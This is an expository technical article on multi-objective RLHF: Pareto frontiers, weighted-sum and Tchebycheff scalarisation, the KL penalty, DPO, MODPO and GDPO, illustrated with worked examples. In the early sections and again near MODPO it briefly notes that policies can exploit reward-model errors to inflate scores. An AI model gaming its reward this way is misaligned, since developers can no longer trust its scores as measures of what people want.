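# Pareto frontiers in multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback, and whether compromise can remove the trade-off

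## Several rewards and one model: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use it because most of what they want from a chatbot is easier to recognise than to specify. They want a model to help the person who is typing, to avoid helping that person hurt anyone, and to give true information, but a change that raises its score on one of these can lower its score on another. Economists and engineers describe such situations with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no score can rise without another falling. Multi-objective RLHF is RLHF with several scores at once, and much of the dispute about it concerns how training can affect that frontier.

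### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts from a pretrained model that already has considerable ability but has learned to continue web text rather than answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, followed by fragments about a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Developers first fine-tune such a model on example answers so that it responds to a question instead of extending it. They then collect comparisons between responses, train a reward model on the comparisons, and adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. Researchers call the language model at this stage a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

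To make a comparison, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Most developers turn these picks into numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which every item has a hidden strength. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

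Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding five to every score would not change any prediction. A reward of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another response to the same prompt.

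The policy with the highest average reward may not be the one people like best, because the reward model only estimates their preferences, and does so well only for responses like those in its training data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, measured this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two scores stayed fairly close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave the higher average score, a sign that part of the policy's gain came from that model's errors.

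Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The standard RLHF objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from π, and π₀ is the reference model, from which training starts. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto one high-scoring answer.

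This maximisation has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference model tilted towards high reward. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely and that differ by one point of reward, and suppose there are no others. With β = 1 the better response ends up with 73% of the probability; with β = 0.25 it ends up with 98%. A response to which the reference model gives no probability at all stays at zero, however high its reward. Distance from the reference model also buys less and less. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so that twice the gain took about four times the divergence.

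Rafailov and colleagues used the exact solution to build direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They rearranged the solution to express the reward of a response as β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Substituting the reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that gradient descent can lower by raising the chosen response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's.

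According to Lambert, DPO tends to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but developers still use it widely because it is much simpler. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. With several rewards, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning matters less than one might expect, because in theory both solve the same penalised problem.

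### Why there are several rewards

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to help plan a bank robbery. A detailed plan is the more helpful response and a refusal is the less harmful one, so an annotator told only to pick the better response has to decide alone how much each quality counts. A single reward model trained on these choices learns a blend of the annotators' weightings that nobody can adjust afterwards.

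Bai and colleagues collected two sets of comparisons instead. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with text-based tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents, and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. The researchers did not define helpfulness or harmlessness and let the crowdworkers interpret them. They expected the two goals to conflict, because a model trained too heavily to avoid harm gives safe but useless responses, while one trained too heavily to help will assist people who mean to cause harm. They did not focus on honesty separately because they thought techniques other than human feedback might serve it better.

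Other researchers do give honesty or truthfulness its own reward. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a practice that was common by then, in which annotators give feedback on each quality separately and developers train a reward model for each, for example helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. In the safety data used in the paper, each pair of responses has one label for which is more helpful and another for which is less harmful, so the two labels can favor different responses. Developers can also add other qualities. For answers to questions about a given text, the paper defines rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness.

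Splitting the feedback also helps to account for disagreement between people. A model that suits the average annotator may not suit everyone, and Zhou and colleagues point out that different groups prioritize the same qualities differently. They train a family of models, each with a different weighting of the rewards, so that each group can choose the one that suits it. Each reward can also represent a group of people, if its reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons. The mathematics stays the same, but a loss to a group of people raises questions of fairness that a loss of relevance or completeness does not.

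### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

With n reward models r₁, …, rₙ and a fixed collection of prompts, every policy has one average score for each objective. The list of these averages is its reward vector:

J(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₙ(π)), where Jᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(x, y)].

The attainable set contains the reward vectors of all the policies under consideration, such as the policies that a given network can represent within a given KL divergence of the reference model. One reward vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the attainable vectors that no other attainable vector dominates.

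| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 |

B dominates C because it scores higher on both objectives. D also dominates C, since the two tie on harmlessness and D is more helpful. None of A, B and D dominates another, because in any pair each policy scores higher on one objective. If these four were the only policies, the frontier would consist of A, B and D, and C would lie inside it. The ideal point takes the best attainable value of each objective separately, which here gives (7, 8), the helpfulness of A and the harmlessness of B. None of the four policies attains it. A policy that did would dominate all the others, and there would be no trade-off.

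A and C have the same average score, 5.5, but only C is dominated. An average across objectives assumes a weight for each objective, and it also depends on the units. Multiplying every harmlessness score by ten puts C far ahead of A on average but doesn't change which options dominate which.

The frontier depends on the rewards, the prompts they are averaged over, and the policies considered. Researchers cannot observe the frontier of a large language model directly, so the curves they plot show the scores of models that someone has trained. Zhou and colleagues call this the empirical front and distinguish it from the Pareto front, which it only approximates.

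### The claim about a fixed frontier

Researchers have handled competing rewards by selecting training data, merging the parameters of separately trained models, or balancing the objectives against each other during training. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that all of these methods "merely force compromises between divergent preferences along a fixed Pareto frontier". They attribute the conflict to training prompts that call for only one quality, and propose rewriting such prompts to call for several.

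To say that a method only moves a model along the frontier is to assume that the model is already on the frontier and that the frontier stays fixed. Either assumption could be false. Huang and colleagues are also inconsistent about this. They write that failing to pass a fixed frontier leads to suboptimal trade-offs, but any trade-off on the frontier is optimal in Pareto's sense. They also describe their training pairs as encouraging the policy to approach the frontier, which suggests the policy is still inside it. Whether compromise can remove the trade-off is therefore three separate questions, which may have different answers.

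Training can move a model along the frontier, as in the step from A to D in the table, which gains three points of harmlessness and loses one of helpfulness. The usual method is scalarisation, which combines several objectives into one number to maximise, most often a weighted sum such as w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. Changing the weights changes the priorities. Whether every point on the frontier can be reached by some choice of weights depends on the frontier's shape, and in particular on whether the attainable set is convex (roughly, whether its edge has no dents). Better optimisation does not remove the need for someone to choose the weights.

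Better training may move a model from inside the frontier onto it, as in the step from C to D, which gains two points of helpfulness without lowering any other score. This step only requires training that makes better use of existing possibilities, but it is easy to mistake for a movement of the frontier itself. It raises the average score by one point, the same as the step from A to D, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two steps. Zhou and colleagues extended DPO to several objectives and proved that their method has the same optimal solutions as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. In their experiments, its empirical front matched or beat those of the alternatives. If the proof applies, any real advantage over reinforcement learning must come from getting closer to a frontier that both methods share.

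Shifting the frontier means making a reward vector such as (7, 8) attainable when no policy could produce it before. Reweighting cannot do this while the rewards, the prompts and the set of policies stay the same, because a new weighting only selects a different member of the same set. A larger network, a different reference model or a looser limit on the KL divergence might shift the frontier. Whether new training data can do so depends on which policies one counts as attainable. If the attainable set contains every policy the network could represent, new data can only bring the model closer to the existing frontier. If it contains only the policies that a given training procedure can produce from given data, new data can shift the frontier. Huang and colleagues seem to have the narrower set in mind, since they attribute the fixed frontier to a lack of diversity in the available data.

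## What shape the frontier has, and which points a weighted sum can find

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to open a locked car. Response A explains in detail how to defeat the lock, response B refuses, and response C describes in general terms what a locksmith would do. One reward model scores each response for helpfulness and another scores it for harmlessness. In that order, the scores are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.4, 0.4) for C. None of the three dominates another, so if the chatbot must always give the same response, all three lie on the Pareto frontier.

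However, no weighted sum selects C. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C always scores 0.4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so A or B always scores higher than C. A response scoring (0.6, 0.6) would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. It would lie above the straight line from A to B, while C lies below it, in a dent in the frontier.

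Such dents are common in finite lists. Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2011) proved in *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* that when a large number of points are scattered uniformly at random over a square, weighted sums can find, on average, only between half and five-sixths of the Pareto-optimal ones. In their experiments the share was about 70%. Real scores are not uniformly random, but a developer who uses a weighted sum to choose among a few finished models or a batch of sampled responses may well miss some reasonable compromises.

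### Random choice fills the dent

A language model does not have to give the same response every time. If it gives A, B and C with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C, its reward vector is

J = (p_A + 0.4 p_C, p_B + 0.4 p_C).

These vectors fill a triangle with corners at A, B and C. An even mix of A and B gives (0.5, 0.5), which dominates C. The frontier is now the straight edge from A to B. C is no longer on it because the attainable set has grown, even though C's own scores are the same.

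The same thing happens with any number of prompts and responses. If a policy follows π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, its reward vector is λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂), which lies on the line segment between J(π₁) and J(π₂). A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the attainable set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose at random) is convex. A cap on the KL divergence from the reference model does not change this, because the divergence of a mixture is never greater than the weighted average of the divergences of its parts.

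Convexity matters because it guarantees that every point on the frontier is optimal for some choice of weights. At any frontier point of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives those weights.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that, for decision problems with finitely many states, actions and steps, and with all stochastic policies available, a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises some weighted sum with strictly positive weights. If some weights may be zero, the maximisers are the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, meaning those that no other policy beats on every objective. Two actions in one of their examples score (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2). They tie when all the weight is on the first objective,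 even though the first action dominates the second.

Qiu and colleagues prove that among deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state, every policy that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is still Pareto optimal. But some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, such as always giving response C, maximise no weighted sum.

The mixing argument is simple when a model makes one choice per prompt, but in a long conversation or a task that involves tools, it makes many choices, and each affects which situations come next. Tossing a coin once at the start to pick a policy, then following that policy throughout, would still give the straight line. Trained policies, however, are usually stationary, meaning they choose afresh at each step with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For more than a decade, researchers believed that the attainable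 sets of stationary policies had irregular shapes, which was the main reason for thinking that weighted sums could not find the whole frontier. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that these sets are convex for problems with finitely many states and actions in which later rewards count for less.

One can see why by counting how often a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's average rewards are linear in these frequencies, and the frequencies only have to satisfy linear conditions, chiefly that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. If two tables of frequencies meet these conditions, so does any weighted average of them. Dividing each action's frequency in a state by the total frequency of that state then turns the averaged table back into a stationary policy. Luo and Pappas (2026) use this argument in *Computing the Exact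 Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* for problems that judge a policy by its long-run average costs.

In these settings the attainable set is also a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, like the triangle. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) showed that each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, and that the policies at neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ in a single state. For a chatbot that answers single prompts, each prompt is a state, so moving along an edge of the frontier means changing the response to one prompt.

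Suppose a second prompt, as common as the first, has two possible responses, D (1, 0.8) and E (0.6, 1). The most helpful policy gives A and D, which averages (1, 0.4). Replacing A with B gives (0.5, 0.9), and then replacing D with E gives (0.3, 1). The frontier is the two line segments joining these three points. The switch from A to the refusal, B, comes first because it gains a full point of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness lost, while the switch from D to E gains only half a point.

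### Why trying many weights can still miss the middle

The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist for every point on the frontier, but these weights may be hard to find. With the first prompt alone, maximizing the weighted sum always selects A at w = 0.51 and B at w = 0.49. At exactly w = 0.5, every mix of A and B has the same weighted sum, so training could return any of them.

Lu and colleagues give two reasons why algorithms that use weighted sums find so few points. First, almost all weights lead to a corner, and a tiny error in a weight that leads to an edge makes it lead to a corner instead. Second, most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, since a problem with a single reward always has a deterministic optimum. A researcher who tried many weights and saw results only at the two ends of a flat frontier could easily conclude that it has a dent.

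Differences between prompts make this less of a problem. In the two-prompt example, any w between 1/3 and 1/2 selects the middle corner, (0.5, 0.9). With thousands of prompts, each with its own rate of exchange between helpfulness and harmlessness, the corners lie close together, so a small change in the weight usually has a small effect.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose adding an entropy bonus to every objective. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and it is highest when the policy gives every action equal probability. The bonus bends the flat edges outwards, so that each set of positive weights has a single best reward vector and similar weights give similar reward vectors. On four simulated robots, with five training runs each, their algorithm scored higher than earlier weighted-sum methods and varied much less between runs than the closest competitor. On the one robot for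 which they compared several bonus sizes, the largest made training stable but lowered the final score, because the policy was by then solving a noticeably different problem. The KL penalty in RLHF smooths the choice in a similar way, since the exact solution to the penalized objective gives some probability to every response that the reference model might give.

### The claim that weighted sums fail in RLHF

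Papers on language models often state that weighted sums cannot find the whole frontier. In *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues train models to answer questions correctly with as few calls to outside tools as possible. They write that fixed weights recover only the convex portions of the trade-off curve. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes the stronger claim that weighted sums "provably" fail to capture non-convex regions. It adds that reinforcement learning creates highly non-linear and non-convex mappings from a policy's parameters to its objectives.

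The theorem behind the claim is correct, but it only matters if the frontier has non-convex regions, and a non-convex mapping from parameters to rewards does not show that it has any. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability of A to 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)) and gives B the rest. Both average scores are S-shaped functions of θ, yet the reward vectors form a straight line. A complicated mapping can make training harder, and may leave it short of the frontier, at parameters from which no small step improves every objective. This can happen whatever the frontier's shape.

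The frontier can have real dents when the available policies are limited. For example, a model that always outputs its most probable response is deterministic, so it cannot mix A and B on one prompt. Even then the loss may be small, because the reward vector is an average over prompts. Given many prompts like the one about the car, a deterministic model could answer half with the equivalent of A and half with the equivalent of B, for an average reward of (0.5, 0.5).

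A network might also be unable to represent the right mixtures. Imagine a model that writes each response in two halves and makes each half permissive with probability t, without taking the other half into account. Two permissive halves produce A, two cautious halves produce B, and one of each produces C. The model's average scores are

helpfulness: t² + 0.8t(1 − t)

harmlessness: (1 − t)² + 0.8t(1 − t).

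At t = 0.5 this gives (0.45, 0.45), which lies below the line from A to B. Raising t always increases helpfulness and reduces harmlessness, so no value of t dominates another, and every policy in this family is on its frontier. But the frontier curves inward between A and B, so maximizing a weighted sum always leads to t = 0 or t = 1 and never to the policies in between.

An actual language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so it can learn to be permissive throughout or cautious throughout. A severe dent of this kind therefore seems unlikely in a large model. The theorems do not rule it out, however, because they assume that every stochastic policy is available.

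Weighted sums can miss efficient designs in structural engineering. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) found frontiers with dents and even gaps when they traded off qualities such as a structure's volume and the stress on it, in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*. They note that weighted sums are sure to reach every efficient design if both the set of designs and the objectives are convex, which is not the case in their field. Stochastic policies meet the equivalent condition because averaging the probabilities of two policies gives another policy, and average rewards are linear in those probabilities. Structural designs can't be combined this way, since choosing at random between two designs does not produce a structure with the average properties of both.

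The theory in the tool-use paper fits this reading. Li and colleagues first train with changing weights and then rank the model's attempts by dominance. They prove that the first stage eventually covers every point that is optimal for some weighted sum, provided it tries weights densely enough and roughly solves the problem for each. If the attainable set is convex, those points include the entire frontier. They report better trade-offs than fixed weights achieve, but the gains could come from getting closer to the frontier, so they don't show that it has a dent. Their other argument against fixed weights doesn't depend on the frontier's shape. Objectives can differ in scale and in how quickly a model learns them, so weights that suit the start of training may emphasize the wrong objectives later.

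### Tchebycheff scalarisation

Tchebycheff scalarisation is an alternative to the weighted sum that can find points in a dent. It compares a policy with the ideal point, multiplies the shortfall on each objective by a weight, and minimises the largest result. For weights λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to one, the quantity to minimise is

maxᵢ λᵢ (Jᵢ* + ι − Jᵢ(π)),

where Jᵢ* is the ideal point's score on objective i and ι is a small positive constant, which makes little difference in most cases.

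In the one-prompt example, the ideal point is (1, 1). A falls short by 1 on harmlessness and B falls short by 1 on helpfulness, so with equal weights each has a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5. C falls short by 0.6 on both objectives, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.3, the lowest of the three. If the model must always give the same response, C is the best choice with equal weights, and it remains so for any weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625.

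If the model may mix responses, the even mix of A and B beats C on this measure too. Tchebycheff scalarisation then has no advantage in coverage, because weighted sums already reach every point on the frontier, but it does offer better control over the mix. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the best policy gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, and scores (0.7, 0.3). Each other weight selects its own mix. A weighted sum with a weight of 0.7 gives A every time. Qiu and colleagues make the same point with a similar pair of actions, and recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation largely for this reason.

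Its guarantee of optimality is slightly weaker. Qiu and colleagues show that the minimisers over all positive weights are the weakly Pareto-optimal policies, and that a minimiser is certain to be Pareto optimal only if it is unique. Consider again their actions with scores of (0.8, 0.7) and (0.8, 0.2), for which the ideal point is (0.8, 0.7). With ι = 0.01 and a weight of 0.99 on the first objective, both actions have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.0099, so the method ranks them equally even though the first dominates the second. Qiu and colleagues also study a smoothed version of the formula that separates such cases more reliably.

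The maximum in the formula makes it awkward to optimise, because the objective that determines its value can change abruptly. Qiu and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that alternates between shifting weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall and improving the policy for the current weights. Each policy update therefore works on a weighted sum, but the weights keep changing. The algorithm only handles stochastic policies, and the paper leaves an efficient method for deterministic policies as an open question. This limits the algorithm's practical value, since the extra coverage would matter most for deterministic policies.

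Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025) nonetheless build a reinforcement learning algorithm around this approach in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among the methods for combining rewards when training language models.

### Scoring the averages or scoring each response

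So far, policies have been judged by their average scores. Luo and Pappas prove that if a formula improves whenever one average improves and the others stay the same, its best policy lies on the frontier. With K objectives, a mix of at most K deterministic policies is enough to produce that policy. The product of average helpfulness and average harmlessness is such a formula as long as both averages are positive. In the example, it favours the even mix of A and B, which scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

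A designer can also apply the formula to each response and average the results. The order of these two steps makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for a product.

| Policy | Average scores | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Even mix of A and B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |

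A and B each have a product of zero, so any mix of the two has an average product of zero, and C is the best choice. The average of the formula's values is called the expected scalarised return, and the formula applied to the averages is called the scalarised expected return. *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, by Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues, proposes an algorithm that maximises the expected scalarised return for non-linear formulas. OpenAI has trained models with a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety.

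Maximising the average product therefore selects a policy that another policy dominates. This is consistent with Luo and Pappas's theorem, which covers only formulas that depend on the averages alone. The average product also depends on whether high scores occur together in the same response.

The designer may have good reasons to want C anyway. Half the time, the even mix gives full instructions for defeating the lock. A thief can keep asking, and has an 87.5% chance of getting them within three attempts. A driver who has locked the keys in the car has a 50% chance of getting no help on the first attempt. Refusing the driver doesn't make up for helping the thief, even though averaging offsets one against the other. C gives both of them a little help every time, but never the full instructions. Averages make more sense for quantities such as the number of tool calls, where a developer mostly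 cares about the total cost.

One could object that A's harmlessness score is too high if detailed instructions for a thief are much worse than a vague answer. If that score is −1 instead of 0, the even mix scores (0.5, 0) and no longer dominates C, and a weighted sum selects C for any weight on helpfulness between 0.6 and 0.7. So a designer can in principle get the compromise response by rescaling the rewards, which changes the frontier itself.

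However, reward models do not provide the right scale on their own, because the gap between two scores reflects only how consistently annotators prefer one response to the other. Annotators might prefer a polite reply to a rude one as consistently as they prefer a refusal to dangerous instructions. Someone still has to decide how much worse the dangerous instructions are, either by rescaling the harmlessness score or by choosing a formula such as the product of the scores.

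## Weighted sums in training, merging and decoding

Even after someone has settled the rewards, their scales and their weights, training does not simply aim for the highest weighted sum, because the standard RLHF objective also penalises moving away from the reference model. With weights w₁, …, wₙ that add up to one, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y).

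The weighted sum R is one number per response, so the exact solution for a single reward carries over:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives R = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the terms in π₀ cancel and leaves

E[β log Z(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π\*.

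### The penalty keeps policies inside the frontier

In the locked-car example, response A gives detailed instructions and scores (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness. B refuses and scores (0, 1), and C gives a general description and scores (0.4, 0.4). Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, and β is 0.25. With equal weights, R is 0.5 for A and B and 0.4 for C, so e^(R/β) is 7.39 for A and B and 4.95 for C. Dividing each response's value by the total for all three, 19.73, gives the probabilities in the second row of the table.

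| Policy | A | B | C | Average scores | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | (0.467, 0.467) | 0 |
| Weight 0.5 on helpfulness | 0.374 | 0.374 | 0.251 | (0.475, 0.475) | 0.016 |
| Weight 0.7 on helpfulness | 0.665 | 0.134 | 0.200 | (0.745, 0.214) | 0.236 |
| Weight 1 on helpfulness | 0.902 | 0.017 | 0.082 | (0.934, 0.049) | 0.733 |
| Even mix of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.405 |

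Without the penalty, the frontier is the straight line from A to B, where the two scores add up to 1. The scores of the policies with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 add up to 0.95 and 0.96, so both policies lie inside the frontier. An even mix of A and B dominates the first, and a mix of 76% A and 24% B dominates the second.

This is not a failure of training, because closeness to the reference model acts as a third objective. The even mix gains 0.025 in weighted reward over the policy in the second row, but its penalty is 0.101 instead of 0.004. Each of the two policies maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness, harmlessness and closeness, so no other policy can beat it on one of the three without losing on another. When Zhou and colleagues compare their method with reinforcement learning, they also treat closeness as an objective. They plot each reward against the KL divergence as well as against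 the other reward, because a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence may mean that the policy is exploiting errors in the reward model.

The penalty can also make a plot of models trained with the same β but different weights curve inwards, even though the attainable set is convex. Full weight on helpfulness gives (0.934, 0.049), and full weight on harmlessness gives (0.049, 0.934). The point halfway between them is (0.492, 0.492), which is better than the (0.475, 0.475) from equal weights. The equal-weight policy does worse because it stays close to the reference model. A, B and C have similar weighted scores when the weights are equal, so moving further away would gain little reward. If β falls to 0.05, equal weights give (0.494, 0.494), while full weight on one reward gives almost exactly (1, 0) or (0, 1). The halfway point is then (0.5, 0.5), so the gap shrinks from about 0.017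 to 0.006 on each score.

### Equal weights and unequal scales

Suppose the harmlessness model used a scale ten times as wide, so that B scored 10 and C scored 4. Equal weights would then give R = 0.5 for A, 5 for B and 2.2 for C, and the policy would refuse more than 99.99% of the time. Weights of 10/11 and 1/11 restore the balance between the two rewards but also make the differences in R larger than in the original example, so β has to rise from 0.25 to about 0.45 to give the same policy as before. The policy depends on each weight multiplied by the scale of its reward and divided by β.

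Developers often rescale the rewards first. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) scaled every reward to run roughly from 0 to 1. Rescaling doesn't guarantee that the rewards have equal influence either. If nearly every response a model is likely to give scores about 0.9 for harmlessness, that reward can do little to distinguish them, whatever its full range.

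Some reinforcement learning algorithms rescale rewards during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When there are several rewards, developers have usually added them up before normalising the total.

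*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two responses in a group. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the other response earns both rewards, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap. The paper's method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The advantages are still ±0.71 when the better response earns one reward but become ±1.41 when it earns both. A final normalisation across the batch of prompts keeps the advantages from growing with the number of rewards.

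The paper also gives an example with three responses, in which the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights this is wrong, because the normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for one reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the other, and they cancel. GDPO preserves more distinctions than GRPO, but it doesn't separate responses whose normalised scores cancel exactly.

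GDPO does solve the problem of scale, since multiplying a reward by ten leaves its normalised values unchanged. In one of the paper's experiments, models learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, against 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO changes the balance between the rewards, which on its own would normally raise one score and lower the other. Both rose, so GRPO must have left the model short of the frontier. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not help, and the model then never learned the format.

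A drawback of this normalisation is that the weights no longer apply to the raw rewards. If one response in a group of sixteen is correct, its normalised correctness is 3.75. If eight are correct, each correct response gets 0.97. The same weight on correctness therefore has a different effect on different prompts, and its effect changes as the model improves. GRPO normalises the total reward, which has a similar effect. Neither algorithm optimises exactly towards the closed-form solution for a fixed weighted sum.

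Changing the weights may also have less effect than a developer expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute the small changes at the higher weights to length being much easier to learn than correctness. But a corner in the frontier would produce the same result, because a range of weights would then select the same policy.

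The developers had more success with a length reward that a response receives only if its answer is correct, which amounts to multiplying the two rewards. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%, so neither model dominates the other. Modest changes in the weights had not produced this trade-off.

*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a model that answers questions using a search engine, because the method keeps the contributions of the separate rewards distinct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to newer methods, describes GDPO as a remedy for the same loss of information.

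### Making each training run cheaper

A developer who wants to offer users a choice of weights may need many models. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, there are 11 ways to divide the total between two objectives, 66 ways with three and 286 with four. Training a separate model for each soon becomes too expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to make each training run cheaper or to use fewer runs.

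Zhou and colleagues still train one model per weighting but leave out the reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), needs comparisons for one objective, say helpfulness, and reward models for the others. It rearranges the closed-form solution to express the helpfulness reward in terms of the policy:

r_help = (1/w_help) · [β log(π/π₀) − w_harm · r_harm] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

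From there it proceeds like ordinary DPO, with a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the helpfulness comparisons.

Suppose annotators choose A over B for helpfulness 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point, while the harmlessness model scores A one point below B. With equal weights, the policy that minimizes the loss keeps A and B in the same proportion as the reference model. This agrees with the table above, where A and B stay equally likely. Ordinary DPO on the same comparisons would make A more likely than B.

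MODPO is only as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model and the reward models it uses. Excluding the reward models, training one model for safety took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with reinforcement learning, or about 24 and 83 hours for the experiment's six weightings. When Zhou and colleagues used reward models in place of human annotators, MODPO did better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. MODPO's lead was larger with a stronger penalty (β = 0.5), but its models had also moved a little further from the reference model, so the comparison was not quite even.

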